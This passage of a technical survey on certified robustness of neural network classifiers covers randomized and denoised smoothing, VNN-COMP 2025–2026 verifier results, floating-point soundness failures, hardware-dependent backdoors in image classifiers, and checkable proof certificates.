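With p = 60% and q = 10%, the certified radius rises from 0.25σ to 0.77σ. This helps mainly when the wrong answers are spread over many classes, as they can be on ImageNet. But the limits on 1,000 class probabilities have to share the permitted risk of error, which makes each limit looser. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces the effective number of classes to between three and five, with no extra passes through the network.

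*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated noisy passes. The method treats the layers before the last one as linear around the image, calculates how noise would spread the class scores, and samples from a simple distribution fitted to the result. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4, this was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing. But the confidence limit covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution, and more samples cannot correct a poor fit. The linear approximation is meant for short noise vectors, while noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 14 on CIFAR-10 and 97 on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues present the result as a formal guarantee, but an evaluator should treat it as an estimate unless the approximation error also has a proven limit.

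### Removing the noise first

A network trained only on clean images often fails on noisy copies, which makes the certified radius small or zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base network on noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead places a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

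Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise of many strengths. They set it to the noise level σ and ran it once per noisy copy. Using a ready-made denoiser with 552 million parameters and a ready-made classifier with 305 million, they certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

The usual gradual denoising process made the images sharper but less accurate, because the model added details not in the original. A deterministic process with 35 denoiser passes worked better than a single pass. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but denoising took 35 times as much computation.

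*DensePure* (2022) denoises each noisy copy 40 times, using 10 steps each time, and takes a vote over the results. With 10,000 noisy copies, that takes four million denoiser passes per image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the single denoising pass but trained the classifier on the noise patterns whose denoised images misled it most. Lei and colleagues dropped the separate denoiser and trained one network to give noisy and clean versions of an image the same internal representation.

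The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at three L2 radii. Lei and colleagues measured the times on one A800 GPU. The accuracies generally come from the best noise level for each radius, so a single classifier may not achieve all the accuracies in a row.

| Method | Draws | Time per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 49% | 37% | 19% |
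| Carlini and colleagues, rerun by Lei and colleagues | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
| *DensePure*, 5 votes, rerun by Lei and colleagues | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 64.6% | 38.4% | 18.4% |
| *DensePure*, 40 votes, original result | 10,000 | not measured | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | not measured | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Lei and colleagues, standard network | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% |
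| Lei and colleagues, deeper network | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

*DensePure* has the highest accuracies at these three radii, while Hedayatnia and colleagues' method is more accurate at 1.5 (56% against 54.6%) and 3.0 (29% against 25.8%). But Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so sampling error could move their results by nine percentage points in either direction. The two methods are too close in accuracy to rank, although *DensePure* needs hundreds of times as many denoiser passes. Lei and colleagues' standard network is much faster than either and may be the best choice for an evaluator with limited computing time.

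Comparisons between papers are also unreliable because the classifiers and test images differ. At a radius of 0.5, the reported accuracy for Carlini and colleagues' method ranges from 61.0% in Lei and colleagues' rerun to 74.0% in *DensePure*. That gap is larger than most improvements reported in later papers. *DiffSmooth* (2023) lists a higher certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 (53.0%) than at 1.0 (48.2%) in its summary of results. The two figures can't both be right for the same method at its best settings, since every image certified at 1.5 is also certified at 1.0.

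### Choosing the noise level

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show both effects. The last column gives 3.2σ, the largest radius that 10,000 draws can certify.

| σ | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
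| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% | 1.60 |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 3.20 |

Without smoothing, the same classifier gets 88.6% of unaltered images right, so smoothing lowers its accuracy on them by 6 to 29 percentage points. The zeros occur because the sample size is too small. With σ = 0.25, even a perfect classifier could not have any image pass at a radius of 1.0.

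Sun and colleagues choose σ separately for each image. An attacker could invalidate the guarantee by changing the image just enough to change σ, so they use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that its choice stays the same for nearby images. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and each certificate gets half of the permitted risk. With 10,000 draws on an RTX 4090, the method took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1.

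In the paper's ImageNet results, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% of images at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The new method, which adapts σ, certified 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6%, beating an earlier adaptive method but not the fixed σ. Adapting σ helps an owner who needs some protection at both small and large radii, but a fixed σ is a better first choice for anyone who needs protection at a specific radius.

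### Running a smoothed classifier

The owner has to sample noisy copies of the input every time the classifier is used, but an ordinary prediction needs fewer copies than certification because it doesn't need a certified radius. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies per prediction on ImageNet, which took 0.15 seconds. Their procedure abstains when the vote is too close, to keep the risk of returning the wrong majority class at 0.1%. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. At the speed Lei and colleagues measured with a diffusion denoiser, 100 copies would take about 2.3 seconds.

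An attacker can exploit the abstentions by moving an input close to the edge of its certified radius, where the correct class may have barely more than half of the vote. The certificate is still valid there, but the classifier would almost always abstain when predicting from 100 copies, because with two competing classes the winner needs at least 67 votes.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the correct class keeps a clear lead. If that class must keep at least 80% of the vote, the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 0.84). For the frog, with σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the radius falls from 0.58 to 0.37. Within that distance, 100 copies would almost always be enough to return "frog".

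## Sampling tools and verifiers on the same problems in the 2025 competition

VNN-COMP, the yearly neural network verification competition, gives every tool the same networks, questions and time limits. In 2025, one of the seven ranked tools relied on sampling and local search, and another had a sampling method for large networks. The results show how often such tools reported a network as safe when it was not.

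### Rules and scoring

The competition groups its problems into benchmarks. In 2025, the 16 benchmarks that at least half the teams voted for formed the regular track, and nine others formed an extended track. Kaulen and colleagues capped each benchmark's total time limit at six hours. The 200 CIFAR-100 problems, for example, had a limit of 100 seconds each. Every team picked one of three types of cloud machine that cost the same to rent. SobolBox, the sampling tool, ran on 64 virtual processor cores without a graphics processor, while α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier, had 32 cores and a graphics processor.

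A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong one, and scored zero for no answer. A tool that guessed "safe" would therefore gain points on average only if it was right more than 15 times out of 16. Tools got no extra points for finishing before the time limit.

On each benchmark, the best tool scored 100 and the others received proportional scores. A negative total counted as zero, which limited how much wrong answers could lower a tool's overall score. SobolBox got −54,170 points on one benchmark under one of the two scoring methods, but this lowered its overall score only from 593.3 to 529.0.

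The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a tool that falsely claims safety loses points only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the false claim receives the same score as a proof.

### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers noticed that some inputs made a network fail on one machine but not on another (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). Different hardware can round the same calculation differently. This matters most for counterexamples very close to the decision boundary, which is where a search ends if it stops as soon as the margin reaches zero.

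The organisers therefore published two sets of results. The strict scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on their own machine, while the tolerant scoring also accepted one that missed by up to 10^−6. The choice of scoring only swapped fifth and sixth place in the overall ranking, but it greatly changed the number of wrong answers.

Under the strict scoring, contradictory answers to the same problem could both earn points. One benchmark has 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN was credited with proving 433 of them safe and refuting the other 647. SobolBox was credited with declaring 795 safe, so at least 362 problems counted as both safe and unsafe. Apparently a near miss still earned points for the tool that reported it but did not count against a tool that had declared the problem safe. No tool that computes guaranteed bounds proved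 more than 433 of the problems safe, which suggests that most of SobolBox's additional claims were false. The tolerant scoring is therefore better evidence of how often a tool was wrong.

The organisers changed how they check counterexamples for the 2026 competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a counterexample's input must now stay exactly within the original limits, while the network's output may miss by up to 10^−4. A near miss in the output earns full points but can't take points from another tool, so two tools can still both score with contradictory answers. On a benchmark of 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and another tool for 17 counterexamples, so at least one problem was credited as both proved and disproved.

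### SobolBox

SobolBox uses only a network's inputs and outputs. The 2025 version worked as follows.

1. Evaluate the network at points from a Sobol sequence, which covers the input range more evenly than independent random draws.
2. Start a local optimiser from the points with the most extreme outputs.
3. Report a counterexample if one turns up.
4. Otherwise, treat the lowest and highest outputs found as the network's limits, and declare the problem safe if no output between them would be a violation.

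The last step makes SobolBox unsound, because the true range of outputs may be wider than the range it found. If its search found no margin below the 0.4 in the first section's frog example, SobolBox would report the frog as safe, while the verifier left it undecided. SobolBox's developer describes its claims of safety as "high-confidence but unsound".

The table shows its 2025 results in the regular track under the tolerant scoring.

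| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | Accepted "safe" answers | Accepted counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 32 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 118 | 43 | 1 |
| Image generators | 5 | 21 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 1,080 | 413 | 215 | 403 |
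| Logic formulas | 2 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 33 |
| Database and video systems | 1 to 308 | 194 | 107 | 0 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400 to 800 | 62 | 19 | 15 | 0 |

SobolBox solved every lattice and taxiing problem, as α,β-CROWN did. But on the sentence-classifier problems, which have 30 inputs, it found counterexamples for only a third of those that α,β-CROWN refuted, and it declared most of the others safe. SobolBox received 55 penalties under the strict scoring and 437 under the tolerant scoring, and all 382 additional penalties came from this benchmark. They applied to 48% of the 795 problems that it had declared safe without penalty under the strict scoring.

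Two benchmarks with even more inputs led to no penalties, but they were weaker tests. In the database and video problems, no tool found a counterexample and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 safe, so a claim of safety could hardly be wrong. In the robustness problems about aircraft parts, only 2 to 16 of the several hundred inputs vary.

The 33 penalties on the logic formulas probably have a different cause. SobolBox likely reported inputs that failed the organisers' check, rather than wrongly declaring networks safe. Half of the 100 formulas have no solution, so if it had declared 33 networks safe, some of those answers would probably have been correct, but it received no credit for any. These problems accept only inputs of exactly 0 or 1, which an optimiser working with continuous values can easily miss. In 2026, SobolBox searched rounded inputs instead and found 49 of the 50 counterexamples without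 a penalty.

SobolBox also made far fewer claims of safety in 2026. The organisers accepted 204, all but one for networks with five or fewer inputs. On the sentence classifiers, it had no claims of safety accepted and found 203 of the 662 counterexamples. Its penalties fell to two, both on image generators with five inputs, so its claims of safety aren't reliable even when the input dimension is small.

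The new version also spends longer searching. In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues list, SobolBox typically took about 66 seconds to declare an ACAS Xu problem safe, while α,β-CROWN usually proved the same problem safe in two seconds or less. The two machines cost the same to rent, so α,β-CROWN's proof was also much cheaper than SobolBox's unsound answer. When a problem had a counterexample, both tools typically found one in under half a second.

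None of SobolBox's 2025 benchmarks tested image classifiers. In 2026, it entered one benchmark of image classifiers with 5,376 input pixel values, where it found four of the six known counterexamples and made no accepted claims of safety. It returns "unknown" when more than 21,201 inputs vary, because its Sobol generator supports no more dimensions than that. It therefore cannot handle perturbations of full ImageNet images, but CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are within the limit.

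### NNV's claims on CIFAR-100

The CIFAR-100 benchmark has 200 problems about two residual networks. NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, declared 190 of the problems safe and reported no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN proved 100 safe, refuted 29 and left 71 undecided. Under the strict scoring, NNV received no penalties and won the benchmark with 1,900 points to α,β-CROWN's 1,290. Under the tolerant scoring, 19 of NNV's claims counted as wrong, and it finished with −1,140 points.

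NNV declared safe all 171 images without a known counterexample, but also 19 of the 29 for which another tool had found one, so its answer was weak evidence that an image was robust. Of its 171 unpenalised claims, 71 were about images for which α,β-CROWN had neither a proof nor a counterexample, and nobody knows how many of those 71 are right.

Kaulen and colleagues do not say which of NNV's methods produced these answers. NNV can compute guaranteed bounds, and for larger networks it also offers conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Conformal prediction is the more likely explanation. Correctly computed bounds could not have certified 19 images that have counterexamples, and NNV certified none of the 200 problems on the similar TinyImageNet network. A software error is also possible.

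If NNV did use conformal prediction, its answers may have been correct claims about random perturbations. The mistake would then be reporting "safe" in a competition where "safe" must hold for every perturbation.

In 2026, NNV declared 93 CIFAR-100 problems safe and found 12 counterexamples without a penalty. α,β-CROWN had 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples that year.

Tools that compute guaranteed bounds also made mistakes. Under the tolerant scoring in 2025, CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT received a total of 39 penalties, 30 of them on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and nnenum received none. The number of penalties doesn't always reflect the quality of a method. In 2026, a new tool called Agate received 955 because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported.

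### What the best verifier settled

α,β-CROWN won in both years. The table gives its results on networks with large inputs.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | 2025: proved | 2025: refuted | 2025: undecided | 2026: proved | 2026: refuted | 2026: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
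| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The verifier settled a larger share of the problems on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-100, and all of them on ImageNet. But the benchmarks also differ in radius, training, time limit and how their designers selected the problems.

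The ImageNet result is especially hard to interpret. Some of the problems let only a single pixel change, and the competition reports do not list how many values vary in each problem or by how much. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems in 2026, including any that let all 150,528 values change, but even such a problem could be easy if the radius was small enough. The time limits averaged 20 minutes per problem, compared with 100 seconds on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

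The Collins Aerospace network has the most inputs, 1.2 million, but α,β-CROWN refuted all six of its problems, so the results don't show whether the tool can prove anything about a network with that many inputs. The traffic-sign results have the same limitation, because no tool proved any of those problems safe.

The changes from 2025 to 2026 are also weak evidence of progress, because the problems were not all the same. α,β-CROWN refuted one VGG-16 problem in 2025 but proved all 18 in 2026, so if the tool's answers were correct, at least one problem must have changed. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, which makes that tool a rough control. NeuralSAT proved 87 CIFAR-100 problems in 2025 and 104 in 2026, but its TinyImageNet total fell from 116 to 100. If its code was unchanged, part of α,β-CROWN's improvement on CIFAR-100 may come from easier problems.

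### How the selection of problems affects the results

These success rates are not robust accuracies, because the designers filtered the images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that CROWN, the basic linear-bound method, could prove robust. They kept some images with counterexamples, about 18% of the CIFAR-100 set, to expose false claims of safety. For the vision transformers, they removed both the images that were easy to prove robust and those on which a heavy PGD attack succeeded, which is why no tool refuted any of the transformer problems.

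Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images correctly and CROWN proves 600 of them robust. The benchmark draws its problems from the other 400. A verifier that proves half of those robust has a success rate of 50% in the competition, even though it and CROWN together have proved 800 of the 1,000 images robust.

A benchmark new in 2026 allows a direct measurement of this effect. Its designer trained six classifiers to be easy to verify, four on CIFAR-10 and two on TinyImageNet, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided, or 5%. The designer then chose ten images per network:

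- two that took up to 10 seconds
- two that took 10 to 100 seconds
- three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds
- three that ran out of time.

On these 60 problems, α,β-CROWN left 22 undecided, or 37%. Most of the increase comes from the choice of problems, since the verifier had already failed to decide 18 of the 60 in the earlier, longer run. The time limits were also shorter, at six minutes on average.

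In the full runs, the share of images left undecided also varied between networks when the image size stayed the same. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, α,β-CROWN left 6.6% of images undecided on the standard network and 14.3% on a wider one. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the shares were lower, at 2.4% and 4.0%, even though the images have four times as many pixels. This is probably due in part to the smaller radius.

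The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer benchmarks. Removing the problems that CROWN solves leaves those that need tighter bounds or branch and bound, which are α,β-CROWN's strengths. A different selection might have produced smaller gaps between the tools, though α,β-CROWN's proofs are no less valid for this.

### Simple and elaborate tools in 2026

The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools, including the deliberately simple SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops if neither settles the problem. In the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but produced only 544 proofs, 27% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. An ordinary attack thus refuted nearly as many problems as the best verifier, but most of the proofs needed more than a single round of bounds.

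SuperSimple's results on image classifiers show the same difference more clearly. On CIFAR-100 it found all 33 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, and on TinyImageNet it found 35, compared with α,β-CROWN's 38. It proved nothing on either benchmark, partly because the benchmark designers had removed the images that CROWN can prove robust. SuperSimple also received 14 penalties, all on the logic formulas.

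Vibecheck took second place. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems in the regular track, compared with α,β-CROWN's 3,164, and received no penalties. It combines established techniques, including linear bounds, exact optimisation and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

The vision-transformer benchmark had a less convincing winner. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, declared all 200 problems safe, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT had proved only 35. It also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, seven of them in a set of 72 problems with only eight known counterexamples. Since no tool found a counterexample for the transformers, ACT received the full 2,000 points and α,β-CROWN's score fell to 61.5.

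ACT may have found a much better way to bound transformers, or many of its claims may be false. The points don't show which, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. NNV benefited from the same weakness in 2025, when it declared 71 of 72 object-detection problems safe and α,β-CROWN proved 61. No tool had a counterexample on that benchmark either, so NNV took first place under both scorings.

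## Checking whether a reported result can be trusted

In the 2025 competition, most false claims of safety were discovered because another tool found a counterexample. A result from a single tool isn't checked this way. Rounding or a bug in the code can make a verifier's proof wrong, and a certificate based on sampling can also be wrong because of a statistical mistake.

### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so calculating 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0 instead of the 1 that the 64-bit format gives. The order of operations also matters, since 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

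Rounding inside the verifier can turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one, which is then mistaken for a proof of robustness. Even a correct proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't fully describe the network in use, because that network also rounds its calculations.

The linear frog classifier from the second section shows roughly how large these errors can be. When a computer adds up n products, in any order, the rounding error is at most about n × u × S, where u is the largest relative error of one operation (6 × 10^−8 in the 32-bit format) and S is the sum of the products' absolute sizes. With 3,072 inputs and weights of about 0.025, S is at most 77, so the error is at most 0.014 (ignoring the constant term). Rounding therefore can't change the sign of a margin of 1.2, but this bound doesn't rule that out for a margin of 0.001.

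Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can lead to false proofs. They efficiently found inputs to a pretrained network that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong answers.

Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network to cause numerical errors in the optimisation solver some verifiers use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested several verifiers on this network. It fooled MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use some form of optimisation. It did not fool the 64-bit version of β-CROWN or three other verifiers.

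### Backdoors that depend on the hardware

Szász and colleagues then built networks that behave differently on different computers. They started with an MNIST classifier trained to be robust at an L-infinity radius of 0.1 and added a "detector" neuron that computes a sum like the one above. When rounding changes the neuron's result, a backdoor changes the network's predictions, and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

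One kind of detector responds to the number format. Others respond to the order of addition, which depends on the hardware, the software and the number of images processed together. The detector that is hardest for verifiers adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it again. The result is 512 in this order, but 0 if the huge number comes first, because all the ones are lost.

The table shows how often each backdoor switched on in deployment and how many of ten verifier setups missed it. The setups included β-CROWN in three configurations.

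| Trigger | Deployments where it switched on | Verifier setups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | whenever the format matched | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to verify | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Even the batch size could change the accuracy. With the easy trigger, using the software library PyTorch on a graphics processor, accuracy was 0.11% with a batch size of one and 98.11% with a batch size of ten.

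The hardest trigger never activated in any of the eight deployments, so the verifiers' answers were correct there. Szász and colleagues still count those answers as failures, because listing every order of operations that a complex system might use is very hard. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such triggers, so the attack matters mostly for networks from an untrusted supplier. For other networks, the main concern is a proof with a margin very close to zero.

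### Covering the deployed network

With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so its intervals always contain the exact values. This makes the intervals slightly wider and may prevent the verifier from using fast hardware. In Ladner and colleagues' competition report, the developers of the verifier PyRAT claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on an ordinary processor, although it can also use a graphics processor.

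Outward rounding corrects the verifier's errors, but the resulting intervals may not contain the deployed network's results. Szász and colleagues prove that they do if the verifier uses the same number format and order of addition as the network, but may not if the order differs. The owner would therefore have to keep the hardware, software and batch size fixed, and repeat the verification after changing any of them. If the order varies from run to run, the verifier needs the order that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard, and they prove that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find it.

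A cruder solution is to widen each neuron's limits by n × u × S, with u taken from the deployed format. The wider limits hold for any order of addition, but the extra width grows from layer to layer. For the hardest detector in 32-bit arithmetic, S is about 34 million and the extra width is about 1,000, so the limits would include 0 and the verifier would no longer miss the backdoor.

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order because it uses whole numbers, which have the same sum in any order as long as no total is too large to store. The owner must then deploy a network with coarser weights, and the proof must apply to that network.

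### Planted counterexamples

Bugs in a verifier's code are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 small networks with known counterexamples that attacks rarely find. The networks have 10 to 75 inputs and sort random points into two classes.

For each network, the researchers chose ten points and planted a counterexample near a corner of each perturbation set, by moving every input value by 98% to 100% of the radius. Training had two goals:

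- At the planted point, the wrong class should beat the right one, but only by about 0.01. A larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find.
- Elsewhere in the perturbation set, the network should give the right answer. PGD kept searching for other counterexamples, and the network trained on the results of the last 300 searches for each point.

Both techniques were needed to keep most of the counterexamples hidden from attacks. With both in use, the average number that stayed hidden ranged from 5.8 to 10 out of ten across four settings. Without the limit on the lead, the average was at most 1.2, and when the network trained only on the latest search, none stayed hidden.

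Zhou and colleagues planted 260 counterexamples and kept the 206 that survived both AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or five million gradients per point. On one network with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, the counterexamples were on average 0.00026 away from a correctly classified point. An attack this large can therefore miss a counterexample even in 25 dimensions, although these networks were trained to resist it.

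Three established verifiers declared some of these points robust:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. On one of them, both tools "proved" all nine unsafe points robust when they split on neurons. Both use the software library auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the averaging windows lie exactly side by side and gave wrong bounds, without a warning, when they did not. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.
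- The 2023 version of Marabou was wrong on 29 of 30 unsafe points on three other networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an outside solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither supported the vision transformers in the set.

A verifier can pass this test and still have a serious bug. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four networks. When the bug shrank the radius and the intermediate bounds, no false claims appeared until the reduction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network. When the bug made the tools skip subproblems at random, no false claims appeared until they skipped 38% to 45% of them, so a verifier that skipped a third of its subproblems could have passed.

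### SoundnessBench in the competition

The 2025 competition included 50 SoundnessBench problems, all unsafe. Kaulen and colleagues list the networks as having about 12,000 inputs, far more than those in the original set. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50 problems. NeuralSAT refuted 30 and wrongly labeled 12 safe, while CORA refuted none and wrongly labeled 18 safe.

Only the tolerant scoring penalised these 30 false claims, apparently because the counterexamples narrowly failed on the organisers' machine. Even so, rounding is unlikely to explain the false claims. If the lowest margin is at most a millionth, a correct proof needs a bound accurate to a millionth, and it is hard to believe that CORA achieved this 18 times.

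α,β-CROWN's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the tool's own team proposed the benchmark. In Zhou and colleagues' earlier tests, it had found no hidden counterexamples on most of the nine network types.

The 2026 set had 60 problems, some of them safe. Five tools each received credit for 14 proofs, presumably of the same 14 problems. The table shows the tools' other results.

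| Tool | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 0 |

A penalty can mean a false claim of safety or an invalid counterexample, and the published results do not separate the two. CORA avoided the previous year's false claims, but it left all the other problems undecided. SuperSimple's ordinary PGD attack found no counterexamples, so the planted ones were still hard to find.

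### Proofs that another program can check

Proving that a verifier has no bugs is usually infeasible because verifiers are large programs written for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an alternative in which the verifier outputs its proof and a much simpler program checks it, so only the checker has to be correct.

For the two-neuron network from the section on proofs, one split on the second neuron was enough. The certificate would record that split and the inequalities needed in each case. If the second neuron is on, ReLU(z₁) ≥ z₁ gives a margin of at least 2x₂ + 2.2, and adding twice the inequality x₂ ≥ −1 shows that the margin is at least 0.2. If it is off, ReLU(z₁) ≥ 0 is enough.

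The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. It doesn't need a record of how the verifier found them. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a calculation exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof certificates to Marabou. The proof is a tree of splits, and the checker works through it branch by branch. If a numerical error has caused a false claim of safety, the check fails at the end of a branch and the user gets a warning. A proof from another solver can then replace the faulty part.

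These certificates can be far larger than a counterexample, which is a single input. Each subproblem at the end of a branch needs its own list of numbers. Suppose each list has 10,000 four-byte numbers. A search that ends in 52 subproblems, the median branch count for one CIFAR-10 network in the section on proofs, would then produce a 2-megabyte certificate. With 63,474 subproblems, the mean for that network, the certificate would take 2.5 gigabytes. No method can guarantee certificates of polynomial size for every robust network unless NP = coNP. Producing certificates added little running time on ACAS Xu, but those networks have only 300 neurons each, so the overhead on image classifiers may be quite different.

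The proof checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker was written in C++, which raised doubts about its rounding and correctness. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including the use of Farkas' lemma. More reliable checking is usually slower, so an earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), offered several modes that balanced reliability and speed differently.

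*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the result as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. It adds that verifiers with probabilistic guarantees still lack certificates, which would require a checker that handles formal probability theory.

Certificates are not yet standard for image classifiers. Marabou was not among the ranked tools in 2025 or 2026, and neither year's competition required proofs of safety. Both competition reports describe this requirement as a long-term goal. Even a checked certificate covers only the arithmetic it describes, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not rule out the backdoors that Szász and colleagues describe.

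### Errors in sampled certificates

Rounding can also invalidate randomized smoothing. The guarantee assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap, so the base network often can't distinguish one image's copies from the other's. After rounding, the last digits of a noisy pixel may reveal which image it came from.

Suppose a noisy value is close to 0.001. If the original pixel was black (0), the value is just the noise, and the 32-bit format stores numbers of this size in steps of 2^−33. If the original was 0.5, the noise was about −0.499, which the format stores in steps of 2^−25, so the sum is also a multiple of 2^−25. Only about one in 256 values from a black pixel would be such a multiple, so a network designed to read the lowest-order bits could distinguish the two originals almost every time.

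Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, constructed an example in which the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 despite a counterexample at distance 0.8. One remedy is to use only whole multiples of a fixed step for both pixels and noise, so the sums are exact. Voráček and Hein report that their sound version takes about the same time as the usual procedure and gives matching certificates on standard classifiers.

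Certificates that don't use sampling have a similar weakness at the edge of the certified radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for perturbations whose computed size is slightly smaller than their true size because of rounding. In the easier of two settings, their attack broke more than half of the guarantees for random linear classifiers.

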